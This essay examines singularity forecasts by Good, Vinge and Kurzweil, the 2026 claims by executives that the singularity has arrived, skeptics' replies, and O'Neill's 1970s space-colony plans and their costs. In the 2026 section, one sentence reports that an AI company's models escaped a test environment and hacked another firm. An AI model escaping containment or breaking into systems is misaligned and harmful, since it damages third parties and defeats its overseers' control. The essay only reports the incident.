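# Singularity skepticism and the record of failed predictions about space colonies

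## What singularity forecasts claim

The technological singularity is a predicted point at which machine intelligence makes technology change so fast that it transforms human life and makes later events impossible to foresee. Forecasters expect computers to match human thinking and then surpass it, and several have given dates. Skeptics often reply that twentieth-century engineers, officials and writers predicted space colonies, Mars bases and routine supersonic travel with much the same confidence, and that the predicted dates passed without them. Whether that reply works depends partly on what the singularity forecasters claimed, and their claims differ.

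The word "singularity" comes from mathematics, where it marks the point at which a function breaks down, usually because its value goes to infinity (*Machines of Loving Grace*, 2025). People have applied it to human history since at least the 1950s. Vernor Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) quotes the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's paraphrase of a conversation with John von Neumann, about technology that seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race". Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, find an earlier version of the idea in the American historian Henry Adams, who extrapolated from the growth of coal extraction and expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. They also cite the researcher Anders Sandberg, who counted nine overlapping theories of the singularity. Most of the debate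 has been about the versions proposed by I. J. Good, Vinge and Ray Kurzweil.

### Good: the intelligence explosion

Good (1966), a statistician, supplied the mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which later writers usually date to 1965. He imagined an ultraintelligent machine, able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design a better machine than people can, the better machine could design a better one still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good called the ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Recursive self-improvement is the current name for this process, in which AI helps to build more capable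 successors that then do the same.

Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century, in a line that Vinge later quoted. That forecast can be checked, but it commits Good to little more than even odds, so one miss is weak evidence of bad judgment. His claim that an explosion would follow is conditional on the machine being built, so a missed date doesn't refute it. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but a machine's ability to design a better one doesn't settle how much better the new machine would be or how long the work would take. If each improvement were smaller and harder than the last, machines would progress without an explosion.

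### Vinge: the horizon

Vinge was a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction. In the 1993 essay, written for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, Vinge started from Good's runaway but drew a different conclusion, that the singularity is the point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Vinge compared it to the gap between animals and people, who can try out possibilities in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. A mind well above the human level would create another such gap, between itself and people. Vinge offered only analogies for what might happen a month or two after such a mind arrived.

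The essay is much more definite about timing. In the abstract, Vinge predicts that the means to create superhuman intelligence will exist within thirty years, which would be 2023. He later notes Charles Platt's complaint that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, and so he gives calendar years, writing that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He used trend extrapolation, which extends a measured past trend into the future. Computer hardware had improved steadily for decades, and three of the four routes he listed depended largely on hardware: computers that "wake up", networks that do the same, and very close links between people and machines. The fourth was biological improvement of the human brain.

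If people agree on what counts as greater-than-human intelligence, they can check whether it has arrived, and Vinge's forecast gives it until the end of 2030. His claim that events will then become unforeseeable is much harder to test. Nobody can say in advance which observations would confirm it, and failed forecasts would not be enough, since forecasters have often failed without superhuman machines around. To Vinge's credit, the essay does describe what the world would look like if the singularity were not coming. Hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because designers could not automate the increasingly complex work of design. Some machines would be very powerful, but none would ever wake up, and people would probably remember the period as a golden age. Nobody knew how much computing power it would take to match the brain. At a 1992 workshop that Vinge describes,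 most participants thought hardware that powerful was ten to forty years away. One minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand, and another suspected they fell short by a factor of up to ten billion.

### Kurzweil: accelerating change

Kurzweil, an inventor who now works at Google, mainly emphasizes acceleration. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) defines the singularity as a future period when technological change is so rapid and its effects so deep that it irreversibly transforms human life, and he expects people to merge with their machines during it. He says the rate of progress doubles every decade. Ten doublings multiply a rate by 1,024, and from this he concludes that the twenty-first century will see about a thousand times the progress of the twentieth, or about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. This claim can't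 be checked as it stands because there is no agreed unit of progress.

Kurzweil's dates can be tested, up to a point. *Machines of Loving Grace* reports his repeated claim that AI will match people at every task by 2029, which is about as testable as forecasts get. He dates the singularity itself to 2045. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs his reasoning for that year. By the mid-2040s, the computing capacity the world produces annually would be a billion times all of today's human intelligence, while the expansion in the early 2030s would not yet be profound enough. One could measure that with an agreed estimate of what a brain can compute. But the hardware total could pass the mark while daily life went on much as before, and then it would be unclear whether the forecast had come true.

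In *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil (2024) keeps the date at "around 2045", but thewording on the size of the change has varied. *Machines of Loving Grace* describes Kurzweil as promising a billionfold increase in intelligence by 2045, while the jacket of the 2024 book gives a millionfold increase. In the newer book, Kurzweil also calls the word "singularity" a metaphor. He says that rates of change will stay finite and that people will enhance their own minds quickly enough to adapt. He therefore expects the limit of what people can understand to recede as they approach it, whereas Vinge expects it to stay in place, at least for anyone who remains an ordinary human.

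These forecasts all depend on exponential growth, in which a quantity multiplies by the same factor in every period. Kurzweil illustrates it with lily pads that double every few days. When they cover less than 1 percent of a lake, its owner feels safe and goes on holiday, but seven doublings later (a 128-fold increase) they cover all of it. The example works equally well for the S-curve, in which growth starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off at a limit, because the pads cannot double again once the lake is full. Suppose that pads start on 1/128 of each of two lakes, but in one lake their growth slows in proportion to the water already covered. After three periods, the unchecked pads cover 6.3 percent of their lake and the slowing ones 6.1 percent, a difference that would be hard to measure. After seven periods, they cover 100 percent and 63 percent.

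As Fisher and Severini explain, Kurzweil grants that each technology follows an S-curve and plateaus, but he holds that a successor takes over each time, so that a "cascade of S-curves" adds up to an exponential. The computing record fits this so far. By Kurzweil's figures, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power when he wrote his 2024 book as it did in 2005, which is between thirteen and fourteen doublings. The disagreement is over whether a successor will always emerge, and whether cheaper computing will bring similar progress to the rest of human life.

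### The announcements of 2026

In a podcast released on July 25, 2026, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman said, "We're now, like, in the singularity." ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) reports that days earlier the company had disclosed that its models escaped a test environment and hacked another firm, Hugging Face. ABC described the singularity as the threshold at which AI can improve itself, which is close to Good's sense. Altman uses the term more loosely. The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism* reports his view that AI has moved along an exponential curve with no single tipping point. It also recalls his June 2025 essay, which placed humanity "past the event horizon" but only "close to" digital superintelligence. That order differs from Good's and Vinge's accounts, in which a superhuman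 machine sets off the singularity.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI companies, answered that none of the executives making this claim, including Altman and Elon Musk, had defined the term. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, Marcus (2026) tries several definitions and finds that none fits. One is technology beyond human control, but people can still switch the machines off. Another is a merger of brains and computers, which has plainly not happened. Marcus also denies that the future has become opaque, and he treats the idea that AI has reached Good's standard as laughable, because current systems could do at most two of the ten tasks he had chosen for a bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage.

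That count is from July. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof, worked out with the company's model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a question about the distribution of prime numbers open since 1859. Two days later Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, posted "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity", according to Mint's *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’*. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) observed that the post named no model and gave no specific evidence. The post is also hard to reconcile with Musk's August 31 prediction that AI would reach a superhuman level at everything digital by the end of 2027. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, read that prediction as a quiet postponement of an older forecast for 2025.

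Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, made more of a case. In Mint's account Wang took the proof to show that machines were becoming smarter than the best human experts, and thought that what they still lacked in other fields was specialized knowledge, infrastructure and experimentation. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, was unimpressed. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) prints LeCun's reply to Musk: there is still no car that drives itself under all conditions, a skill most 17-year-olds pick up in about 20 hours, and no robot comes close to an untrained 8-year-old. (One reader objected that the 17-year-old had had 17 years of training.)

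Everyone in this exchange accepts the proof, but they disagree about what it is evidence of. Good's definition requires superiority in all intellectual activities, so a triumph in mathematics is not enough, though it is debatable whether driving is an intellectual activity. Vinge required only greater-than-human intelligence, and the Riemann proof is a serious candidate for meeting that looser standard. Kurzweil's standard is whether human life has been irreversibly transformed, which neither the theorem nor the car settles.

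### Never, much later, or unknowable

LeCun and Marcus deny that the singularity has begun, but a person could agree with them and still expect it in 2029. Skepticism about the forecasts takes at least three forms, which require different evidence.

Some skeptics hold that the singularity will never happen. Vinge names the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle, who argued against machine minds on principle, and Fisher and Severini list the possibility of non-biological intelligence among the basic questions that divide the two sides. Missed deadlines give this position little support, since repeated delays don't show that something is impossible. Skeptics who hold it also have to address Good's definition, which concerns what a machine can do. A machine without understanding or consciousness might still design better machines.

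Others hold that the singularity will happen much later than its advocates think. Marcus allows that superintelligence may come someday, "most likely not this decade", and puts Kurzweil's merger of brains and computers decades or even centuries away. A record of failed predictions bears most directly on this view. The usual way to use such a record is to pick a reference class, the set of past cases to compare with the new one, and work out its base rate, the share of those cases that turned out a given way. Suppose someone collects 40 dated forecasts of large new technologies and finds that 8 came true on time. The base rate is 20 percent, which is a reasonable starting estimate for the next such forecast. If the same person had collected only forecasts about computing, and 12 out of 20 had come true, the starting estimate for the same prediction would be 60 percent. The estimate therefore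 depends a good deal on who chose the cases and how. A collection of famous failures would give a low base rate because of how the cases were chosen, a problem called selection bias.

The remaining position is that nobody can know. Fisher and Severini come close to this view when they call the dispute a philosophical disagreement about history and technological change, which technical expertise cannot settle. They cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's point that even detailed knowledge of today's AI cannot give us certainty about a general intelligence that does not exist yet. This uncertainty is a problem for what they call strong transformationalism, the belief that the change is inevitable, which they find in both Vinge and Kurzweil. It is much less of a problem for Bostrom, who said only that the change was likely, provided that current trends continue and superintelligence is feasible.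 It is also a problem for confident skeptics, because if the date is unknowable, they cannot rule out 2045. Vinge seems to have felt some of this uncertainty. In the 1993 essay, Vinge insisted that if the singularity can happen, it will, but Vinge's *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* also lists a 2007 talk titled "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?"

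## The comparison with space colonies, set out as an argument

In June 2008 the American engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum published a special report on the singularity. In its introduction, *Waiting for the Rapture*, the editors asked readers to keep in mind how long people have wanted to escape death, and mentioned the belief's nickname, "the rapture of the geeks". Two contributors, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the philosopher Alfred Nordmann, drew on the history of technology instead. Over the next three years the writers Annalee Newitz and Charles Stross published their own objections. Together, these four critics make most of the space-colony argument, but none of them makes all of it, and they disagree about what the past shows.

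### Imagination and evidence

In a short statement, Pinker said that being able to picture a future does not make it likely, or even possible. He listed futures from his childhood that never came: domed cities, commuting by jet pack, underwater cities, mile-high buildings and nuclear-powered cars. These few counterexamples are enough to show that picturing a future clearly is not a reliable reason to expect it, even though Pinker picked them because they had failed.

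That list does not include space colonies. Pinker (2009) came closest to mentioning them the following year in a short essay, *If You Insist*, which repeated the domed cities and nuclear cars and added meat grown in dishes. He also recalled the film *2001*, which depicted missions to Jupiter, suspended animation and humanlike mainframe computers by that year. The filmmakers expected too much of spaceflight but did not foresee the laptop, so their characters still used typewriters. Some predictions can miss their date and still come true. Singapore approved the sale of chicken grown from cells in 2020, and talking to a computer is now routine.

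Pinker concluded in 2009 that nobody can predict how technology will change everything, which is as much a problem for confident skeptics as for believers. He applied this to his own predictions, ending a list of what cheap personal genomics might bring with "But then again, maybe not." He argued that predictions go wrong because a technology's effects depend on how billions of people judge its costs and benefits. Few people, for example, want a refrigerator that comes with a help line.

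By 2023 Pinker was objecting to long chains of reasoning. In a passage reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he describes discussions of existential threats from AI as cut off from every source of knowledge "outside the theater of the imagination", with one dubious assumption piled on another. Each uncertain assumption a forecast depends on does make it less likely to be right. If a forecast needs five things to be true, and each has an 80 percent chance given the ones before it, the forecast has a 33 percent chance. But a result becomes more likely when there are several ways to reach it. Vinge listed four routes to superhuman intelligence. If each had a 20 percent chance of working, and they were independent, the chance that at least one would work would be 59 percent.

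### Two readings of the past

In *Singular Simplicity*, Nordmann (2008) denied that technology is speeding up. His grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aircraft, antibiotics and nuclear power, and child mortality in industrialized countries fell by 80 percent in those years. Nordmann, born in 1956, had mainly seen computers improve. His only comment about space is that he had also seen men walk on the Moon, "with little to come of it".

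This has some force against Kurzweil's claim that progress is accelerating, though it depends heavily on which inventions one counts. One reader of the article shared Nordmann's impression until he tried to list what had changed since about 1957. The objection hardly affects Good's argument, because the intelligence explosion he describes doesn't depend on whether the previous fifty years were exciting.

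Nordmann's stronger objection is to extrapolation. In 2002 people could send a computer 2 bits a minute through a brain-machine interface, and by 2006 they could send 40, or about five letters. Enthusiasts concluded that the method would be as fast as speech by 2020. A straight line through the two measurements gives about 170 bits a minute in 2020, or about twenty letters. If the rate instead multiplies by 20 every four years, as it did from 2002 to 2006, it exceeds a million bits a minute. Two measurements aren't enough to choose between these projections, and neither accounts for Nordmann's point that sending the bits takes so much concentration that speaking is easier.

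He also tries to explain why competent people accept such forecasts. Researchers scrutinize extraordinary claims in their own field, but in a large project that spans several fields they have to trust their colleagues' claims and hope the pieces fit together. A group of experts can therefore come to share a forecast that none of them has checked. This explanation would apply about as well to space colonies, which need rocket engineers, ecologists and economists, as to AI. But it assumes the forecast is wrong, which has to be shown separately.

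Newitz reads history in almost the opposite way. In the 2010 Gizmodo article *Why the Singularity isn’t going to happen*, Newitz compares the singularity to Heaven and describes a believer who expected potato chips to bring on ecstasy once it arrived. Newitz's historical examples are penicillin and industrial machinery, which the article calls "Singularity-level" technologies. Penicillin cured diseases that had killed people for centuries, but bacteria then evolved resistance. Pamphleteers of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries promised an age of leisure, but Friedrich Engels found industrial Manchester full of pollution and ruined lives.

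These are cases of technologies that arrived and worked. If penicillin was of the same order as the singularity, then things of that order do happen, which fits poorly with the title. Newitz does give a reason to doubt a future without new problems, and so to doubt the happier parts of Kurzweil's forecast. But Newitz overstates this point in saying that penicillin left people "just as vulnerable to disease" in the long run, at least if Nordmann's figure for child mortality is any guide.

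### Stross against both visions

Only Stross attacked both space colonization and the singularity. He writes science fiction, including the novel *Accelerando*, which many readers took for advocacy of the singularity. In *The High Frontier, Redux* (2007), he explained why he found it hard to write believable stories about colonies, starting with travel to the stars. Suppose a 2,000-kilogram capsule carries one person to Proxima Centauri, the nearest star, in 42 years. It has to travel at a tenth of the speed of light, or 3 × 10⁷ meters per second, so its kinetic energy is ½ × 2,000 × (3 × 10⁷)² = 9 × 10¹⁷ joules, and braking at the other end takes as much again. The total is about five days of the world's electricity at the time, even with perfect engines and no fuel to carry.

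Stross thought travel within the solar system would be less expensive. He estimated that a mature rocket system might take a tourist to the Moon for about $1 million, not counting the return trip, and that a space elevator could eventually bring the price below $100,000. But he argues that people would have no reason to stay. Oil companies, for example, staff platforms in hostile places with crews who work a long shift and go home. He quotes the novelist Bruce Sterling, who said he would believe in people settling Mars when people settle the Gobi Desert, which is far more hospitable and far cheaper to reach.

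Stross was arguing against space settlement, meaning places off Earth where people live permanently and raise families. He did not rule out stations with rotating crews. In his 2009 predictions, quoted in Centauri Dreams' *Space Voyaging a Century Out* (2009), he says "Forget it" about colonization but expects there will probably be a moon base. He also did not think colonies were impossible. In a comment on Slashdot (2007), he argued that they are very hard without breakthroughs that may not come, that they will not repay the investment, and that people want them for reasons that are "essentially quasi-religious".

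Stross turned to the singularity in June 2011 with *Three arguments against the singularity*, which CodeProject reprints. He concedes that he can't prove that a human-level AI won't quickly turn itself into something godlike, but he thinks it unlikely because few people would want to build that first AI. Stross argues that customers want a car that drives where they tell it to and a robot that does the housework. They have no use for a machine with motives of its own, and if such a machine had rights, its owner might not be allowed to switch it off. He therefore expects machines with the intelligence of "the serving hand rather than the commanding brain".

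In both essays, Stross grants that engineers might achieve the goal and asks who would want it. Neither essay argues from a list of failed predictions.

The economist Robin Hanson was unpersuaded. In *Stross on Singularity*, a post on Overcoming Bias, he replied that most thoughtful believers also expect designers to leave out human failings, and that this leaves open when AI will appear, how fast it will improve and how fast the economy will grow as a result. Good's ultraintelligent machine, for example, could be perfectly obedient. A comment on Hanson's post quoted Stross as saying that he was "not convinced that the singularity isn't going to happen" and was mostly tired of its cheerleaders.

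Stross connected the two subjects in a later conversation. According to notes by Nick Beckstead, then a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, Stross considered colonization extremely challenging for biological humans. Radiation causes cancer, and an independent colony would have to replace an industrial civilization that probably needs a billion people. Stross found it hard to see how a colony could manage with fewer than hundreds of thousands. Existing institutions are also bad at funding ventures that might take a century to show a return. He saw no insurmountable obstacle, however, even to reaching other stars with advanced AI or uploaded minds (human minds copied into computers), though he did not regard it as settled that either technology is possible in principle.

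On this view the prospects of colonies depend on the prospects of AI. Suppose that advanced AI has a 40 percent chance of arriving this century, and that the chance of colonies is 50 percent with it and 1 percent without it. The overall chance of colonies is then 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.01, or 20.6 percent, and nearly all of that depends on AI arriving. The twentieth century had no such AI, so if Stross is right, its colony forecasts were very likely to fail whatever the long-run prospects of AI were, and their failure is weak evidence about AI. Any current prediction of colonies that relies on AI to build them is also subject to every doubt about AI.

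### The premises

Put together from these materials, the argument goes like this:

1. Forecasts of a singularity resemble the old forecasts of space colonies, and of similar futures, in relevant ways.
2. Those futures failed to arrive.
3. The causes of that failure also apply to AI.
4. So forecasts of a singularity deserve little credence.

The astrophysicist Adam Becker, in the book *More Everything Forever*, finds many of the same people and hopes behind the visions of space colonies and the singularity, and the programmer Maciej Cegłowski compares computing with aviation, which advanced for decades and then slowed down. Whether these similarities are relevant depends on why the hopes for space colonies failed, so the claim about causes has to be judged before the claim of resemblance. It matters that space enthusiasts and AI enthusiasts grew up on the same novels if enthusiasm for those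 novels made the space forecasters careless about cost, but not if nobody lives on Mars because living there is expensive and earns nothing.

The word "failed" also fits only some of the colony predictions. A forecast that people would be living on the Moon by 2000 failed because nobody was. But some of the best-known colony plans were conditional claims that something could be built by a certain date if society chose to pay for it. If society doesn't pay, the claim remains untested, and counting it as a false prediction would be unfair, though it is fair to fault anyone who assumed that the money would come.

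Critics name several largely unrelated causes, but Sterling gives the same one for both visions. He saw no way to make the Gobi Desert profitable, and in a commentary quoted by Edge he wrote that a singularity "has no business model". Companies now sell AI all over the world, so the remark has aged badly as a claim about AI in general. It is harder to dismiss as a claim about the singularity, because a market for useful assistants is not yet a market for a machine that surpasses its owners. But a developer who wants to get ahead of rivals has an obvious use for a machine that designs better machines, which is a more direct reason than anyone has had to settle Mars.

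Pinker now gives a cause that has no counterpart in the case of space colonies. Scott Alexander, a blogger who has argued with Pinker about this for years, quotes him in October 2026 in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. Pinker holds that every intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and that its knowledge of the world can come only from observation and experiment. Alexander replies that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense. He cites work by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto finding that a single factor explains about 80 percent of the variation in AI systems' scores on any given benchmark. He also recalls a 2017 spoof paper that used the same reasoning to argue that machines can never be larger than people, because "large" might mean tall, wide or heavy.

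Alexander has the stronger argument about whether the word "intelligence" means anything. The objection about experiments is harder to answer, because a cleverer chemist still has to wait for the reaction to finish. If such delays are long enough, they would prevent an intelligence explosion, whether or not anyone had ever predicted space colonies. The comparison with those predictions therefore adds nothing to this part of the skeptic's case, which has to rest on what is known about AI and research.

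### A weak conclusion and a strong one

"Little credence" has a weak and a strong reading. The weak reading is that vivid descriptions by novelists and executives are not evidence, so they give nobody a reason to believe in a singularity. The strong reading is that the singularity probably won't happen.

The weak version is correct, and most defenders of singularity forecasts could accept it. It removes one bad reason for belief but leaves the others intact. Someone who thought a singularity was 10 percent likely on the evidence, then raised that to 30 percent after reading a good novel, should return to 10 percent. The argument gives them no reason to drop to 1 percent. It also does not address Kurzweil's main case, which rests on the measured price of computing. A skeptic needs something like Nordmann's attack on extrapolation to answer that case.

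The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz applies the weak version more broadly. In *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (The Irish Times, 2026), Véliz calls predictions guesses influenced by what the guesser wants, and uses two sets of forecasts about AI disasters as examples. In 2023, nine forecasters gave a 30.5 percent chance that AI would kill most of humanity by 2200. A study of 89 superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) and other experts put the chance of extinction through AI by the end of this century at 0.38 percent. Véliz concludes from the gap between these estimates that "we are clueless".

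Some of that spread arises because the questions differed: the nine forecasters considered a period about a century longer and an outcome short of extinction. But the gap is too wide for that to be a satisfying explanation, and Véliz is right that somebody must be badly wrong. However, Véliz also judges the superforecasters "probably closer" to the truth, which someone entirely clueless could not do.

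To reach the strong version, a skeptic has to add either a base rate or a cause. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) offers something like a base rate for predictions of doom. People predicted that nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming would each destroy civilization, none of them has, and now many people expect AI to do it. The article grants that each prediction also has its own reasoning, which people should judge separately. That concession matters a good deal here, because if one of these predictions had come true, nobody would have survived to record it, so any such list can contain only failures.

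The physicist Michael Nielsen, in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, asks how much a person would have to know to be very confident. He accepts any probability between 0.1 and 0.9 for human-level AI. He thinks an estimate of 0.01 would require a deep insight into how human thought compares with computing, and he doubts that anyone has it. If a singularity requires human-level AI and then two further steps, and each of the three has a probability in Nielsen's range, the product can be anything from 0.001 to 0.73. A skeptic can still reach a very low number without claiming certainty about any single step, though a believer can reach a high one just as easily.

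### Would the argument rule out every new technology?

An exchange from November 2026 is a useful test of this reasoning. In a video, Anandi Hattiangadi, a philosopher at the Institute for Future Studies in Stockholm, argued that there is no basis for thinking AI will probably become smarter than people by 2030. Hattiangadi said that forecasters rely on recursive self-improvement, but none of them can say exactly what operations a machine would need to perform to build something smarter than a human. If they knew, Hattiangadi argued, they would have built it already. Hattiangadi concluded that there is no rational basis for concern.

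The mathematician Olle Häggström, who works at the same institute, replies in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies* (2026) that this argument proves too much. He points out that it uses only one fact about superhuman AI, which is that it doesn't exist yet. The same reasoning would justify dismissing every technology that nobody has built. It would also justify dismissing most forecasts of economic growth, because economists expect growth to come mainly from new technology. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford said that anyone who looked to the atom for a source of power was "talking moonshine". The next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. By Hattiangadi's standard, Rutherford was justified, and an official who threw away the letter that Szilard and Einstein sent to President Roosevelt in 1939 would have been justified too.

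One success of this kind can't show that superhuman AI is likely, and a skeptic could list many ideas that never worked. But it does refute the general rule that people may ignore a technology until someone can specify it. Häggström also notes that the argument's conclusion is ambiguous. It may mean that the chance of smarter-than-human AI by 2030 is negligible, or that people should ignore the possibility whatever the chance is. Hattiangadi is right to ask those who call it likely by 2030 for their reasons. But if they have no good ones, it doesn't follow that the chance is negligible, and people reasonably worry about dangers that are far from likely.

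Another problem with the demand for exact operations is that AI developers don't write out their systems' operations one by one. They set up a training process that produces a system whose workings they only partly understand. Natural selection produced human intelligence without any specification.

Häggström's objection doesn't apply to the argument from space colonies as long as the argument keeps its premise about causes. The claim that colonies failed because they cost too much and earned nothing, and that the same is true of AI, is about two particular technologies. It might be false, but it doesn't rule out every invention in advance. Without that premise, the argument is only that people once imagined wonderful things that never came, and are now imagining another. The same reasoning would have counted against atomic weapons, which H. G. Wells put into a novel in 1914.

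Space colonies are also an awkward precedent for Hattiangadi's standard because people did have something close to a blueprint for them. In the 1970s the physicist Gerard K. O'Neill and his colleagues worked out what shape their habitats would be, what they would be made of and where the material would come from, but nobody has built one.

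## Possible but not worth paying for: the space colonies planned in the 1970s

O'Neill taught physics at Princeton. In 1969, "almost as a joke", he gave the most ambitious students in an introductory course the problem of housing people in open space, using only the materials and technology of the time. The answers looked better than he expected, and he spent several frustrating years trying to publish them before Physics Today accepted an article. Most old visions of the future are too vague to check, but *The Colonization of Space* (O'Neill, 1974) gave dates, masses and prices, so we can see which of his assumptions were wrong.

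### The cylinder, L5 and the mass driver

O'Neill thought that nearly everyone who had considered space colonies had a "hangup" about putting them on planets. His full-size habitat is a hollow cylinder 6.4 kilometers across and 32 kilometers long, with people living on the inside of the wall. The cylinder spins so that the wall presses on their feet as the ground does on Earth. The apparent gravity is 4π²r/T², where r is the radius and T is the rotation period. A radius of 3,200 meters and one turn every 114 seconds give 9.7 meters per second squared, compared with 9.8 on Earth.

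Strips of land alternate with strips of window, and movable mirrors outside reflect sunlight through the windows to make day and night. A single spinning cylinder would behave like a gyroscope and resist turning to face the Sun through the year. O'Neill therefore joined two cylinders that spin in opposite directions, so that their spins cancel and the pair can turn. Farms occupy a ring of smaller cylinders, each with the climate its crop needs. He assumed the structure would use steel cables no stronger than engineers could have made in the 1920s.

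He put the colony at L5, a point on the Moon's orbit that is equally far from the Moon and Earth. An object there keeps pace with the Moon and, if nudged, circles the point instead of drifting away.

Most of the building material would come from the Moon. A payload has to reach 2.4 kilometers per second to escape the Moon and 11.2 to escape Earth. Energy rises with the square of speed, so launching a kilogram from the Moon takes about a twentieth of the energy. The Moon also has no air, so a machine on the ground can throw material straight into space. O'Neill's preferred machine, which he later called a mass driver, is a linear electric motor that uses magnetic fields to accelerate a bucket along a track. At escape speed the bucket brakes, releasing its 9-kilogram load, and then returns for another. At the acceleration he chose, 288 meters per second squared, the bucket needs 10 kilometers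 of track to reach that speed. If the machine launched one load a second and ran only one week in four, it could throw more than 300 times its own mass of 1,500 tons in six years.

The first colony, Model 1, would have a mass of 500,000 tons, only 10,000 of them from Earth, mostly hydrogen for making water. O'Neill allowed $425 a pound for freight from Earth to L5. At that rate, lifting the other 490,000 tons from Earth would have cost about $460 billion in 1972 dollars, fourteen times as much as the Apollo program, so the plan depended on lunar material.

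According to 99% Invisible, hardly anyone disputed that engineers could build a space colony, though many environmentalists disliked the idea. NASA ran summer studies of space colonies in 1975, 1976 and 1977. In the first, 28 physical and social scientists spent ten weeks on the problem and found no insurmountable obstacle. They replaced O'Neill's first pair of cylinders with a wheel and surrounded it with a thick, heavy shield of lunar slag against radiation. O'Neill's physics was sound, but his first inventory of materials left out a great deal. In the study's cost appendix, *Space Colonization Cost Parametrics*, the colonists launch 12 million metric tons from the Moon, 24 times the mass of his entire Model 1.

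### Dates with a condition attached

O'Neill expected each colony to serve as the industrial base for a larger one. The table gives his four models, with populations for a pair of cylinders. The higher figures are the most people that conventional farming inside the colony could feed.

| Model | Length | Radius | Population | Earliest date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 km | 100 m | 10,000 | 1988 |
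| 2 | 3.2 km | 320 m | 100,000 to 200,000 | 1996 |
| 3 | 10 km | 1 km | 200,000 to 2 million | 2002 |
| 4 | 32 km | 3.2 km | 200,000 to 20 million | 2008 |

He called this the "earliest possible schedule" and wrote that people could build such places "if we so choose". The schedule was therefore conditional, and he was fairly consistent about the condition. In July 1974, he told supporters in the *Newsletter on Space Colonization* (1974) that a date in the late 1980s was perhaps "not, after all, completely unreasonable", and added that his group dealt in "practicality, not prophecy". Two years later, in *Space Colonies*, O'Neill (1976) wrote that the first colony could be in place before 1990 if work began at once "with determination and drive".

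Nobody began. Government support in 1975 came to about $40,000, so the schedule was never tested.

But O'Neill also made at least one real forecast. In his book *The High Frontier*, he estimated that a colony was possible within 15 years and unlikely to take more than 30, according to Ad Astra (2017), the magazine of the National Space Society, which promotes space settlement. The 30-year figure was a judgment about what people would do, and it had failed by about 2007. Others were bolder. In 1975 Don Fuqua, who chaired the House subcommittee on space science, said of the colonies, "It's something that will happen". The L5 Society, a group of O'Neill's supporters, adopted the slogan "L5 in '95!", which even Simberg (2018), a sympathetic aerospace engineer, calls clearly optimistic.

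In a fair tally of predictions, the 30-year estimate counts as a miss, and Fuqua's remark is an undated forecast that has not come true so far. The 1988 date does not count at all, so skeptics can't cite it as a failure and nobody can cite it as evidence that colonies were ever close.

People can also test the parts of a conditional claim separately. For example, O'Neill's budget depended on the price of launching things from Earth, and NASA later built the Space Shuttle, whose engines he was counting on.

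### The price of a launch

O'Neill estimated that Model 1 would cost $30.7 billion in 1972 dollars, spread over six years. Apollo had cost about $33 billion. His total included $17.3 billion for transport ($8.5 billion for freight to L5, $6.6 billion for freight to the Moon and $2.2 billion for passengers). The remaining $13.4 billion was for launch vehicles, equipment and salaries. If transport turned out to cost ten times as much and everything else stayed the same, the total would be about $186 billion, more than five times the cost of Apollo.

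The factor of ten is, if anything, generous to the plan. NASA's *Space Shuttle* (1972), a fact sheet from the month after President Nixon approved the program, estimated that a launch would cost $7.7 million with liquid-fueled boosters or $10 million to $13 million with solid-fueled ones, which the agency later chose. The Shuttle was supposed to carry up to 65,000 pounds and fly 30 to 40 missions a year. In *Space Shuttle Costs*, Pielke (2011) reports that he and Radford Byerly added up the actual spending and found that a launch cost an average of $1.2 billion, in 2010 dollars, during the operational years from 1982 to 2010, and about $1.5 billion with the years of development included.

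By the price index Pielke used, $1.2 billion in 2010 was worth about $280 million in 1972, more than twenty times NASA's estimate. With a full 65,000-pound load, that is roughly $4,400 a pound to low orbit, which was as far as the Shuttle went. O'Neill had allowed $425 a pound for delivery all the way to L5.

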